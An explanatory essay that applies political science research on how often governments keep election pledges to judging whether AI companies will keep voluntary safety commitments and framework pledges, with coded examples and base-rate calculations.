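# What research on election promises implies for trusting AI companies' safety pledges

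## Election pledges and AI safety pledges

An election pledge is a political party's commitment before a vote, usually in its printed program, to carry out a policy or bring about an outcome. Political scientists have compared such pledges with what governments then did since the 1960s. An AI safety pledge is an AI company's commitment to test its systems, report on them, secure them or withhold them. Companies made their first major safety pledges to a government in 2023, so their record is still short. The longer record of political parties may help in judging which safety pledges AI companies are likely to keep.

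For both elections and AI safety, "pledge" here means a commitment to something that an outsider can later show happened or did not happen. For example, "We will publish a report on every major model we release" is a pledge, while "We take safety extremely seriously" is a vague promise because it contains nothing that anyone could check.

### Why political scientists study pledges

Researchers' interest in pledges comes from the mandate theory of democracy, in which parties offer voters rival programs, the voters choose, and the winners carry out the program they ran on. If democracy works roughly like that, government policy should resemble the winning party's program, and researchers can check whether it does. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge uses the term "promissory representation" for the traditional picture, in which representatives made "promises to constituents, which they then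 kept or failed to keep". Thomson, Royed and colleagues start from that picture in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges* and ask when it is accurate.

Pledges have audiences besides voters. Factions inside a party press to get their aims into the program because a written commitment constrains the leadership. Where coalition governments are normal, parties also use their programs as opening positions in negotiations.

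Gerald Pomper made one of the earliest pledge studies in 1968, on the platforms of the US parties, and returned to the subject with Susan Lederman in 1980. Other scholars used the saliency approach, measuring how much a party's program emphasized each policy theme and comparing that with later government spending in the same area. The pledge approach is finer-grained. A researcher identifies the statements in a program that are definite enough to test, then rates each one, usually as fully, partially or not fulfilled. The choice of method also matters for AI companies, because a company can write at length about safety and spend a good deal on it without keeping any particular promise.

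Separate national studies are hard to combine if each researcher defines "pledge" differently. Thomson, Royed and their co-authors therefore worked out common definitions, recoded older data to fit them, and added thousands of new pledges. In a summary of the article, which appeared in July 2017, Thomson and colleagues put the total at over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns. The twelve countries, all democracies with organized parties, are the United States, Canada and ten in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, Sweden, Germany, Austria, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Bulgaria.

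The project is useful largely because public opinion about election promises doesn't match the evidence. In 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that the MPs they elect try to keep their campaign promises. Some scholars are also doubtful, including the political theorist Bernard Manin, who wrote in 1997 that voters cannot reasonably suppose that candidates will necessarily honor their commitments. But researchers have found that most governing parties (parties that hold executive office after the election) at least partly fulfill a clear majority of their testable pledges. The project's book, *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson), reaches the same conclusion for most of the countries, most of the time.

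These findings do not flatly contradict each other, because the survey asked how hard politicians in general try, while the researchers counted results, and only for statements specific enough to test. Their count leaves out vague promises that came to nothing, which voters may still resent. Thomson and colleagues also report that people who are skeptical of parties in general can often judge correctly whether a party kept a specific promise. That seems to us a good reason to start from the specific wording of an AI company's pledge rather than from a general impression of the company, favorable or not.

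### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023 the administration of President Joe Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

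The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its eight commitments fall under three headings:

- **Safety.** Companies will carry out red-teaming, which means attacking their own models, or having outsiders attack them, to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses. They will also work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments.
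- **Security.** Companies will protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. They will offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws.
- **Trust.** Companies will develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on significant new models, give priority to research on risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

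The companies said they intended these commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The wording on scope changed between the first two rounds. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the benchmark was the company's own most advanced model. The September wording would therefore cover a smaller company's new flagship model that still trailed GPT-4, which the July wording excluded. Judging whether a company kept its pledge requires knowing which text it signed.

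Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to tell the public about it. Almost everything the companies promised is work, such as testing, reporting and research, but none of the eight commitments obliges a company to withhold a model that tests badly.

That promise came ten months later, on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen companies that signed. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the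 United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. By February 2025 the UK government had added more organizations to the list.

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA's archived copy, 2024), the signatories promised to manage the risks of their frontier models, to be accountable for doing so, and to be suitably open about it. In practice, each company agreed to a sequence of tasks to be carried out for its models. It would set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless reduced, assess its models against those thresholds before release and, as appropriate, during training, and explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

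This last promise is a conditional pledge, which binds only if a stated event occurs, and the companies control much of the condition. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. They may also change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

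Each signatory of the Seoul commitments was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Three of the best-known frameworks are older than the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is the oldest of the three. Its second version, from October 2024, required Anthropic to adopt stricter security and deployment standards once a model reached certain capability thresholds, such as being able to give certain kinds of help with chemical or biological weapons. A comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 introduced published roadmaps of safety goals and reports that quantify the risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. By the end of May 2026, the policy had gone through eight versions.

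Some promises in AI companies' safety policies are very exact. In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That may well be right, but the change also shows how easily a company can rewrite such a commitment.

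OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), focuses on three areas of capability, one of which is cybersecurity and another biology and chemistry. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out its two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model has "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must then cover development as well. In August 2026, after early evidence that a coming model might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced a temporary slowdown and a future revision of the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

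Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, and had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, according to the version list in its *Frontier Safety*. The design is similar. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes protocols for identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. The company then looks for signs that a model has reached one of these levels and prepares plans to reduce the risk.

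Governments have continued to collect joint pledges. At the end of September 2026, six AI firms signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Donald Trump, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, but the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

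### Where the comparison is weakest

Most election pledges promise something that the party wants to do, like cutting a tax or expanding a program. If the party fails to do it, something probably got in the way. Most of the explanations that Thomson and colleagues test are reasons why a willing party might be unable to deliver, such as coalition partners, the lack of a legislative majority, a second chamber, a weak economy, or a short term in office.

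A promise not to release a model is different because a company can keep it without a coalition partner's agreement. But the company may no longer want to keep it once it has paid for the model and its rivals are about to release theirs. This is a self-restraint pledge, a pledge not to do something its maker will probably want to do later. The nearest equivalent in the party data is probably the status quo pledge, a promise to keep something as it is. Status quo pledges are a minority, and Thomson and colleagues analyze them separately.

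Restraint may be more in a company's interest than this suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once they heard they had lost candidates over it. If so, staff would act somewhat as factions do in a party. Companies also sometimes hold back. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). We give Amodei's argument limited weight because it is a chief executive's account of his own company's conduct, and because he also calls the commercial pressure in the other direction "very real".

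The problem affects some safety pledges more than others. Publishing a report or running a bounty program is an ordinary task, so a company that promises one is much like a party that promises a new program. The comparison is weakest for the promise to stop, which would matter most if a model turned out to be dangerous.

A company can also amend its safety framework whenever it likes, even shortly before a pledge falls due, whereas a party cannot edit the program it ran on in a past election. The company may therefore end up complying fully with a framework that no longer contains the original promise.

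A reader assessing a particular pledge can start by checking whether its wording allows anyone to test it. If it does, the share of comparable past pledges that governing parties kept gives a starting estimate, which the reader can raise or lower for the conditions that made parties more or less likely to follow through. The reader can then consider who would notice a breach and penalize the company, and whether the pledge has any legal force. The next steps are to check what trackers and researchers have recorded about the companies so far, and to see how well the reasoning holds up on promises to pause, where it is hardest to apply. The reader should estimate the chance that the company will keep the pledge only after these steps.

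## Deciding whether a statement can be tested

Before judging whether a company will keep a promise, a reader has to establish that someone could tell whether it was kept. Thomson and colleagues faced the same problem with election programs, which mix definite proposals with a lot of sentiment. They count a statement as a pledge if it commits the party to "one specific action or outcome" and a researcher can clearly determine afterward whether it occurred.

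A pledge can use fairly soft language. "We will" and "we promise to" qualify, but so do "we support" and "we favor", as long as the party backs the proposal without reservation. The deciding factor is whether anyone can test the proposal. "We support a ban on fur farming" would be a pledge, because a ban either becomes law or doesn't. The researchers reject "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" as rhetoric, despite its firmer verb, because no evidence could settle whether the government had done it.

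To test a pledge, researchers need to be able to gather evidence and argue from it, but they don't need certainty. They also allow for partial fulfillment. If a party promises to cut a tax rate from 20% to 15% and the government cuts it to 17.5%, the pledge is partially fulfilled.

Most people use the word "promise" differently from researchers. Krishnarajan and Jensen (2021), in *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?*, ran experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark, varying who made a political statement, how firmly, on what subject, and whether it included numbers. Respondents treated a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. Researchers do nearly the reverse, counting a statement as a pledge if it can be checked, even if it is unrealistic. For example, Republican platforms in the US have regularly pledged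 a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which Thomson and colleagues consider unlikely to pass without unrealistically large majorities in Congress. It still counts as a pledge because anyone can see whether the amendment exists. A sincere tone can make an uncheckable statement feel like a pledge, so a reader's first impression of a company's statement is a poor guide to whether it is one.

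### How far trained coders agree

Even specialists disagree about which statements count as pledges. Nine researchers independently coded the same part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 program, and between them they marked 99 statements as pledges. Thomson and colleagues found that, on average, a pair of researchers had both marked 74% of these statements, or about 73.

The researchers agreed more when they judged outcomes. Seven of them classified 40 pledges, five from each of eight countries, as fully, partially or not fulfilled. Average agreement across the 21 pairs of researchers was 93%.

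Recognizing a pledge is probably harder than judging whether a government kept it, but the gap of 19 points overstates the difference. The first test used a strict formula that gave two coders no credit for agreement when both passed over a statement that a third had marked. The second test was lenient because all seven researchers worked from the same evidence, which the specialist on each country had collected and, where necessary, translated. The test doesn't show whether seven people searching separately would have found the same laws and budget figures.

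That matters more for companies than for governments, because governments publish their laws, decrees and budgets, while much of a company's safety work leaves no public record. Two people judging the same safety pledge might easily disagree because they found different evidence, so the 93% figure is probably too optimistic for companies' pledges.

Agreement on what counts as a pledge was higher in tests within individual countries (80% in Ireland, 87% in Spain, 88% in the Netherlands and 94% in Sweden) than in the nine-person test. This may be because researchers who work on the same country interpret statements in similar ways. For a safety pledge, it seems sensible to have two people code the wording separately and then compare their results. Each should write down what would count as keeping the pledge and what would count as breaking it before looking at what the company did.

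### Specific promises and vague ones

Studies find that governing parties keep most of their testable pledges, but they don't show that specific promises are more reliable than vague ones. Researchers discard vague promises before they start counting, so they have no fulfillment rate for vague promises to compare with the rate for specific ones. They couldn't calculate one for promises like "respect for families", because no result would count as failure.

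Some researchers define a pledge more broadly than others, so one could study promises of intermediate precision by checking whether governments kept the additional statements less often. Thomson and colleagues report that the American and British studies tested their coders with a broader definition and reached 84% agreement, within the range of the four countries that used a narrow one. A narrow definition therefore doesn't obviously make coders more consistent. The agreement figure doesn't measure whether governments kept the extra pledges.

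The most direct evidence on precision comes from the political scientist Tracy Sulkin. In *Campaign Appeals and Legislative Action*, Sulkin recorded which of 18 issues 391 candidates for the US House of Representatives raised in their television advertisements in the 1998, 2000 and 2002 elections, compared this with their later activity in Congress, and found that legislators followed through on the issues they had campaigned on. In an interview for the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Do a candidate's promises match their deeds when elected?*, Sulkin said that candidates who discussed an issue were more active on it afterward than those who ignored it, but that it made no difference whether they had been vague or specific. Candidates gave more detail when the race was close, which had little to do with how much they cared about the issue.

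This is a useful warning against treating detail as a sign of sincerity, but Sulkin used a much lower standard for follow-through than the pledge researchers do. A legislator only had to introduce or co-sponsor a bill on the issue. Someone who had promised to "conserve the environment" and someone who had published a detailed plan could both meet that standard with the same bill, even if it had little to do with the plan and never became law. The finding is about whether specific language reveals interest in a subject, and it leaves open whether specific commitments are more likely to be fulfilled.

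Advertisements that only attacked an opponent did differ from the rest. Candidates who ran only attacks on an issue were no more active on it than candidates who never raised it. If companies behave like candidates, a chief executive's complaints about a rival's safety practices are weak evidence of what their own company will do.

This evidence isn't a reason to think a company is more likely to keep a safety pledge just because the pledge is detailed. Detail is useful because it lets people tell whether the company has broken the pledge.

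### Why parties and companies write vaguely

In a 1972 paper on the strategy of ambiguity, Kenneth Shepsle offered a theory of why candidates might prefer to be vague. He treated a vague candidate as a lottery over the policies the candidate might adopt. Whether voters like the lottery depends on their attitude to risk.

Suppose policies run from 0 to 10 and a voter's ideal is 0. One candidate promises 5. A rival is vague, and the voter thinks 0 and 10 equally likely. The expected distance from the voter's ideal is 5 in both cases. If the voter's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, it is 25 for the clear candidate and averages 50 for the vague one (half of 100), so the voter prefers the clear candidate. But some voters care mostly about getting exactly what they want, and to them a compromise is almost as bad as defeat. If their dissatisfaction grows with the square root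 of the distance, it is about 2.2 for the clear candidate and averages about 1.6 for the vague one, so they prefer the vague candidate. Voters like this whose ideal is 10 would reason the same way. The vague candidate can therefore beat the centrist when the electorate is divided between these two groups, because both can hope to get exactly what they want.

In survey experiments published in 2009, Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling found that ambiguity did not repel voters on the whole and sometimes attracted them. Partisans in particular assumed that a vague candidate from their own party held views close to theirs, but they didn't assume that a vague candidate from the other party held views far from theirs.

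AI companies have some of the same reasons to be vague. A company addresses safety-minded staff, investors, customers and regulators with one document. An employee who wants a strict rule about stopping and an investor who wants no rule may both prefer "appropriate measures" to a definite rule halfway between. Sympathetic readers may also interpret vague wording generously. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, acknowledges that it had been easy to think the company was committing itself irrevocably, although Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. That is one person's observation, but it fits the experimental result.

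Joint pledges also tend to be loosely worded, because every company has to be willing to sign them. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments gave the same text to companies with very different businesses, including some that largely do not develop their own models. They recommend tailoring commitments to particular kinds of company, and stating both the goal and the evidence that would be enough to show that a company had met it.

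Companies also say that the science isn't ready, a reason parties can seldom give. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) said the company could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. This reason deserves to be taken seriously, because Anthropic has run into trouble when trying to be precise. The February version set a threshold for AI that automates AI research: a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this might mean doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and that doubling productivity need not double progress. Anthropic chose progress in capabilities in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published that April.

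Anthropic changed the threshold again in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company explained that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace was constant or slowing. It also changed the test from whether the trend "could lead" to further acceleration to whether this "seems likely". Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That difficulty looks genuine, but both changes seem to make the threshold harder to cross.

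An outsider usually can't tell whether a company wrote a vague sentence because it was unsure or because vagueness was convenient, but it helps to ask whether the company could have been exact. Uncertain science is a good excuse for a loose definition of dangerous capability, but a poor one for leaving out the date of a report or the name of the person who can stop a release.

Companies may also find it easier to be precise about a goal when they don't firmly commit to it. Anthropic describes the goals in its published Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". Yet *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal that is among the most testable things the company has published. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, that is at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its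 bug bounty program. The company said in advance that it would judge this by a report comparing the two sets of findings, and it expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

### Eight sentences coded

The table applies the election researchers' definition to two phrases from the White House commitments and six from Anthropic's documents. This sample is too narrow to compare Anthropic with its rivals. An action is something the company will do, and an outcome is a result it will bring about. Status quo and conditional pledges have their own codes. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards that includes filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

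| Wording | Source | Code | What decides the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Anthropic, July 2026 | Action | The reports are public and dated |
| An internal method that "matches or exceeds" bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks | Anthropic, February 2026 | Outcome | The company named a deadline and a comparison |
| "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Anthropic, April 2026 | Status quo | Existing safeguards supply the baseline |
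| "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", if clearly in the lead with a highly capable model | Anthropic, July 2026 | Conditional | A delay is observable, but the company judges the condition |
| "empowering trust and safety teams" | White House, 2023 | Untestable | Nobody has defined empowerment |
| Work with others "as appropriate towards developing a technical framework" for identifying AI-generated content | White House, 2023 | Untestable | The company decides when work is appropriate |
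| "we will strive to avoid" lowering roadmap goals simply because of failure to meet them | Anthropic, July 2026 | Untestable | Effort and motive are hidden |
| "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard, if possible at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | Anthropic, July 2026 | Untestable | Outsiders can't observe the costs or measure the effort |

The promise of regular Risk Reports is the easiest to check. Anthropic links to a first report from February 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August. Since July, a report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a coder still has to decide in advance which date to use when measuring the interval between reports. The publication date is the natural choice because Anthropic promised to publish.

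Anthropic marked the jailbreak goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the company announced a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters. A careful coder would check what happened to the chemical weapons part before rating the goal as fully or partially fulfilled. The company deserves some credit for wording that allows this check.

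Status quo pledges need a fixed baseline. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant dangers didn't call for it. A company can thus keep a safeguard's name while changing what it covers. To detect such changes, a reader needs a saved copy of the list of protections in force on the day of the pledge. Some items, such as whether a bug bounty exists, are easy to check later, but the strength of a filter is much harder to verify from outside the company.

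The conditional pledge is hard to test mostly because of its condition. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model by the same threshold for automated research that it reworded in April and July, so each rewording also changes when the promise to delay applies. The promise also requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. An outsider could observe a delay but might never learn whether the pledge required one. It therefore seems best to code the condition separately from the promised action, and to treat the pledge as testable only where outsiders can observe both.

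"Empowering trust and safety teams" comes from a sentence that also covers safety research, privacy, protecting children and managing risks. The first step is to split that sentence, because a company could do well on one item and do nothing on another. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had fulfilled them, so the researchers had to develop their own before scoring the companies. Researchers in the election studies would have dropped a phrase like "empowering trust and safety teams".

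The three qualifying phrases in the table cause different problems:

- **"Strive"** turns a promise about a result into a promise about effort. Deleting the word often repairs the sentence, but not here, because Anthropic would still be promising not to lower goals "simply because" it had failed to reach them. It could always cite another reason.
- **"As appropriate"** leaves the company to decide whether it has any duty at all. If it does nothing, it can answer that nothing was appropriate. The phrase may spoil only part of a sentence: the Seoul signatories promised to assess models before release and, "as appropriate", during training, so the promise about release remains testable.
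- **"Comparable cost"** looks like an economic test, but applying it requires knowing what a safeguard cost a rival and what it would cost the company. Rivals rarely publish such figures. Anthropic adds that it will not necessarily delay anything in this situation, so even a visible failure to match the rival would not show a breach.

Each untestable promise has a version that someone could check. The dates and periods here are only illustrations:

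- **Trust and safety teams:** *By 1 March we will publish a rule allowing the head of trust and safety to block any model release, and we will report each use of it within 30 days.*
- **Identifying AI-generated content:** *By 30 June we will submit a draft standard for labeling AI-generated video to a standards body that we name today.*
- **Roadmap goals:** *We will not lower a goal or postpone its deadline during the 90 days before it falls due.*
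- **Rivals' safeguards:** *If an evaluator that we name today rates a rival's published safeguard above ours, we will adopt it within six months or publish our estimate of what it would cost.*

These versions are narrower than the originals. A company could give its trust and safety team a formal veto without the money, staff and access to information the team also needs. This is a real drawback of precision, and a company might reasonably prefer a different test, but it should be able to say which one.

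A precise pledge can also be undemanding. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to share its final, unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. In July it changed this to "a large number" of employees, "at least 200", citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The figure makes "a large number" specific enough to test, but the new promise is weaker than the one it replaced. Outsiders also can't count the recipients themselves, so they would have to rely on employees or on the outside review of procedural compliance that Anthropic has promised to commission roughly once a year.

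## Setting a starting rate from governments' records

A reader with a testable pledge can next ask how often parties and presidents have kept comparable ones. That frequency is the starting rate. It is best to set it before considering the company's own situation, because a vivid detail, such as a sincere chief executive, can easily lead the reader to overlook the general record.

The twelve-country study by Thomson and colleagues provides the most data. The counts here come from the accepted manuscript, which covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns, slightly fewer than the article published in 2017. Both versions reach the same main conclusions. In the manuscript, parties that went on to govern made 8,547 of the pledges and at least partially fulfilled 5,044 of them, or 59%.

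Individual governments vary widely around that average. British governing parties at least partially fulfilled 86% of their pledges (494 of 575). In Sweden, the rate was 87% (112 of 129) for three single-party minority governments and 68% (92 of 135) for a majority coalition. The lowest rates were in Ireland, Bulgaria, Austria and Italy. For the United States, Thomson and colleagues report an average of over 60% for the president's party.

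The Swedish comparison is useful because it holds the country constant, but it covers only four governments. The three minority governments were all Social Democratic and the coalition was center-right, so sharing power may not explain the whole 19-point gap. The British figure comes from five governments between 1974 and 1997, each formed by one party with a parliamentary majority. The 86% rate may be a fair estimate for a party that nobody else in government can block, but not for politicians in general.

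### Taking out the pledges to change nothing

Some of the 8,547 pledges were status quo pledges. Governing parties made 755 of them and at least partially kept 671, or 89%. A government can often keep such a pledge by doing nothing, so these pledges raise the overall rate. The rate for pledges of change is easy to work out:

- **Pledges of change:** 8,547 − 755 = 7,792
- **At least partially fulfilled:** 5,044 − 671 = 4,373
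- **Rate:** 4,373 ÷ 7,792 = 56%

The correction is only three points because status quo pledges make up 9% of the total, and it would be larger for a document that contained more of them. If half of a company's pledges were promises to keep existing safeguards, and the company kept each kind of pledge at the same rate as governments do, it would keep over 70% of its pledges without being any better than a government at delivering change.

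The 89% rate probably doesn't apply to AI companies, though. Thomson and colleagues expected governments to keep most status quo pledges because large governments change policy in small steps. AI companies change their products and policies much faster, as the many versions of Anthropic's safety policy suggest. Maintaining a safeguard also takes work, because the company has to make it effective on new models and against new attacks. For a company's status quo pledge, it seems safer to start near 56% and move up only if keeping the pledge requires no work.

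### Full and partial fulfillment

All the rates so far count partial fulfillment as success because the Italian and Spanish data recorded only whether a pledge was at least partially fulfilled.

German data suggest that when governments deliver on a pledge at all, they usually deliver in full. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a German foundation, found that the government completed about two-thirds of the 188 measures and goals in the 2013 agreement between the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats in full, and almost 80% at least in part. For the 294 projects in the same parties' 2018 agreement, Sustainable Governance Indicators' *To what extent can the government achieve its own policy objectives?* puts the figures at 73% in full and another 5% in part.

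But the German rates probably overstate how often parties fully keep what they told voters, because they cover promises in coalition agreements. Parties negotiate these after an election, dropping or diluting many of the promises their partners won't accept. After Austria's 2024 election, 45% of the pledges made by the three parties that formed a government appeared at least partially in their coalition agreement, and only 27% appeared in full, according to a research poster published by the Austrian Parliament. In earlier Austrian coalitions, an average of 51% appeared at least partially. The poster also gives an average of 55% for pledges that governing parties at least partially fulfilled, which is close to the twelve-country rate for pledges of change.

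The distinction between full and partial fulfillment matters more for many safety pledges than for taxes. Half of a promised tax cut gives taxpayers roughly half the benefit. But if a company promises to test every major model before release and tests nine out of ten, a coder might reasonably call that partial fulfillment, even though the untested model could be the dangerous one. If partial fulfillment of a pledge wouldn't be good enough, the starting rate should be lower than 56%.

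### The record of recent US presidents

PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, has tracked the promises of every president since Barack Obama. It rates outcomes, not effort. A year into Joe Biden's term, PolitiFact explained that only full enactment counts as "Promise Kept", while partial enactment counts as "Compromise", so readers can calculate separate rates for full and partial enactment.

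The figures for Obama come from PolitiFact's *Obameter*, which tracked 533 promises, though its ratings add up to 526. The figures for Biden and for Donald Trump's first term come from *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?* (Jacobson and Putterman, 2025), which puts the number of promises Trump kept at "about 24".

| President | Rated | Kept | Compromise | Broken | Fully kept | At least partially kept |
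|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, two terms | 526 | 255 | 146 | 125 | 48% | 76% |
| Trump, first term | 102 | 24 | 23 | 55 | 24% | 46% |
| Biden | 99 | 33 | 32 | 34 | 33% | 66% |

Trump and Biden fully kept about half of the promises they kept at least partially, a much smaller share than in the German agreements.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the presidents. Jacobson and Putterman warn that Obama's results are hard to compare with the others' because PolitiFact followed five times as many promises for him and he had eight years to work on them. A longer list probably includes more minor promises, which may be easier to keep. Journalists chose which promises to follow, whereas the election researchers try to code every testable pledge in a program. The twelve-country study's US data end in 2001, so the two sources don't cover any of the same presidencies.

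Academic work on Trump and Biden is thinner. *Campaign Promises to Public Policy* (Ergul 2024), an undergraduate honors thesis, found that Biden had fulfilled 55.26% of the promises examined and Trump 42.10%. Those percentages fit a sample of 38 promises per president, of which Biden fulfilled 21 and Trump 16. If so, the gap is five promises, and Biden still had nine months in office when the thesis appeared. The thesis also quotes a much higher figure from earlier literature, about 75% for presidents from Woodrow Wilson to Jimmy Carter. Without common definitions, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the presidents and how much from the way promises were counted.

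Trump's second term shows the risk of relying on a record that is still incomplete. In January 2026 Trump told an audience in Detroit, "I've kept all my promises, and much more". Jacobson and Sherman (2026), in *Trump says he's kept all of his campaign promises*, reported that he had kept about 19% of the 75 promises PolitiFact was tracking. The scorecard on PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter* has since changed to 15 kept, 3 compromises, 3 broken, 22 stalled and 32 in the works.

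Trump had at least partially kept 18 of the 21 promises with a final-sounding rating, or 86%, but those 18 were only 24% of all 75 promises. The 24% is too harsh because it treats unfinished work as failure, while the 86% is too flattering because a president can keep a promise at any time, but a promise with no deadline often can't be called broken until the term ends. Most AI safety pledges are also recent, and many have no deadline, so anyone quoting a company's rate should say how it counts pledges that are still pending.

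### Counting pledges by importance

A fulfillment rate usually gives every pledge the same weight. If a party keeps its nine minor pledges and breaks its one major pledge, its rate is 90%. If voters care as much about the major pledge as about the other nine together, weighting by importance would lower the rate to 50%.

*Which Promises Actually Matter?* (Mellon 2021) tested how much weighting promises by importance changes the fulfillment rate for the British Conservatives' 2017 program. The weights came from a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people compare options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can infer how much each feature matters to them. Promises about the European Union counted seven times as much as under equal weighting, promises about immigration six times as much, and miscellaneous administrative promises less than half as much. Weighting the promises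 this way lowered the party's fulfillment rate by 21 percentage points.

An article in The Conversation (2019) gives the two rates as 69% before weighting and 48% after. The government kept a pledge to make maps of school buildings available to parents, but broke its pledge to cut net migration below 100,000. According to PoliticsHome, it carried out only four of the ten pledges that the public considered most important.

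A third count of the same program, by a volunteer project called the Policy Tracker, was lower still. It included more subjective statements and rated 29% of the pledges as fulfilled, with another 55% in progress when the government called the 2019 election. Someone could therefore cite 69%, 48% or 29% as one party's record over two years, each based on a defensible method.

Taking 21 points off every starting rate would be wrong, however. The 2017 government was unusual because its term was cut short before it had completed its central task, leaving the European Union. Ergul found that Trump and Biden, by contrast, were more likely to fulfill promises on issues that the public considered important. Governments don't keep only trivial promises, either. Thomson and colleagues point out that the British Conservatives kept pledges to sell public housing and privatize state companies, and that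 the Republicans under Ronald Reagan at least partially kept pledges to cut taxes, deregulate and tighten eligibility for food stamps.

The evidence shows that a government can keep most of its promises and still break the ones people care about most, though it doesn't establish that important promises are generally less reliable than unimportant ones. A company could likewise keep nine promises about reports and research grants and break the one about withholding a dangerous model. Its overall score is therefore not a reliable estimate of the probability that it will keep its most important pledge.

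Keeping a promise is also different from achieving its purpose. PolitiFact rated Biden's promise to expand access to affordable housing a "Compromise" because his administration took some steps to increase access, but the shortage got worse during his term. A company can likewise publish every safety report it promised without its models becoming safer.

### What would have happened anyway

Governments carry out many of the pledges made by parties that lost the election. Thomson and colleagues found that 45% of opposition parties' pledges in Germany were at least partially fulfilled. The rate was lower in Britain, where the winning party has more control, and relatively high in the United States, where the party without the presidency held majorities in Congress for most of the period studied.

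The researchers suggest several reasons. The governing party may have made a similar pledge, or the policy may have been one that any government would adopt. Governments also sometimes take a popular idea from their opponents and claim the credit. In all these cases the outcome matches the pledge but may owe little to the party that made it.

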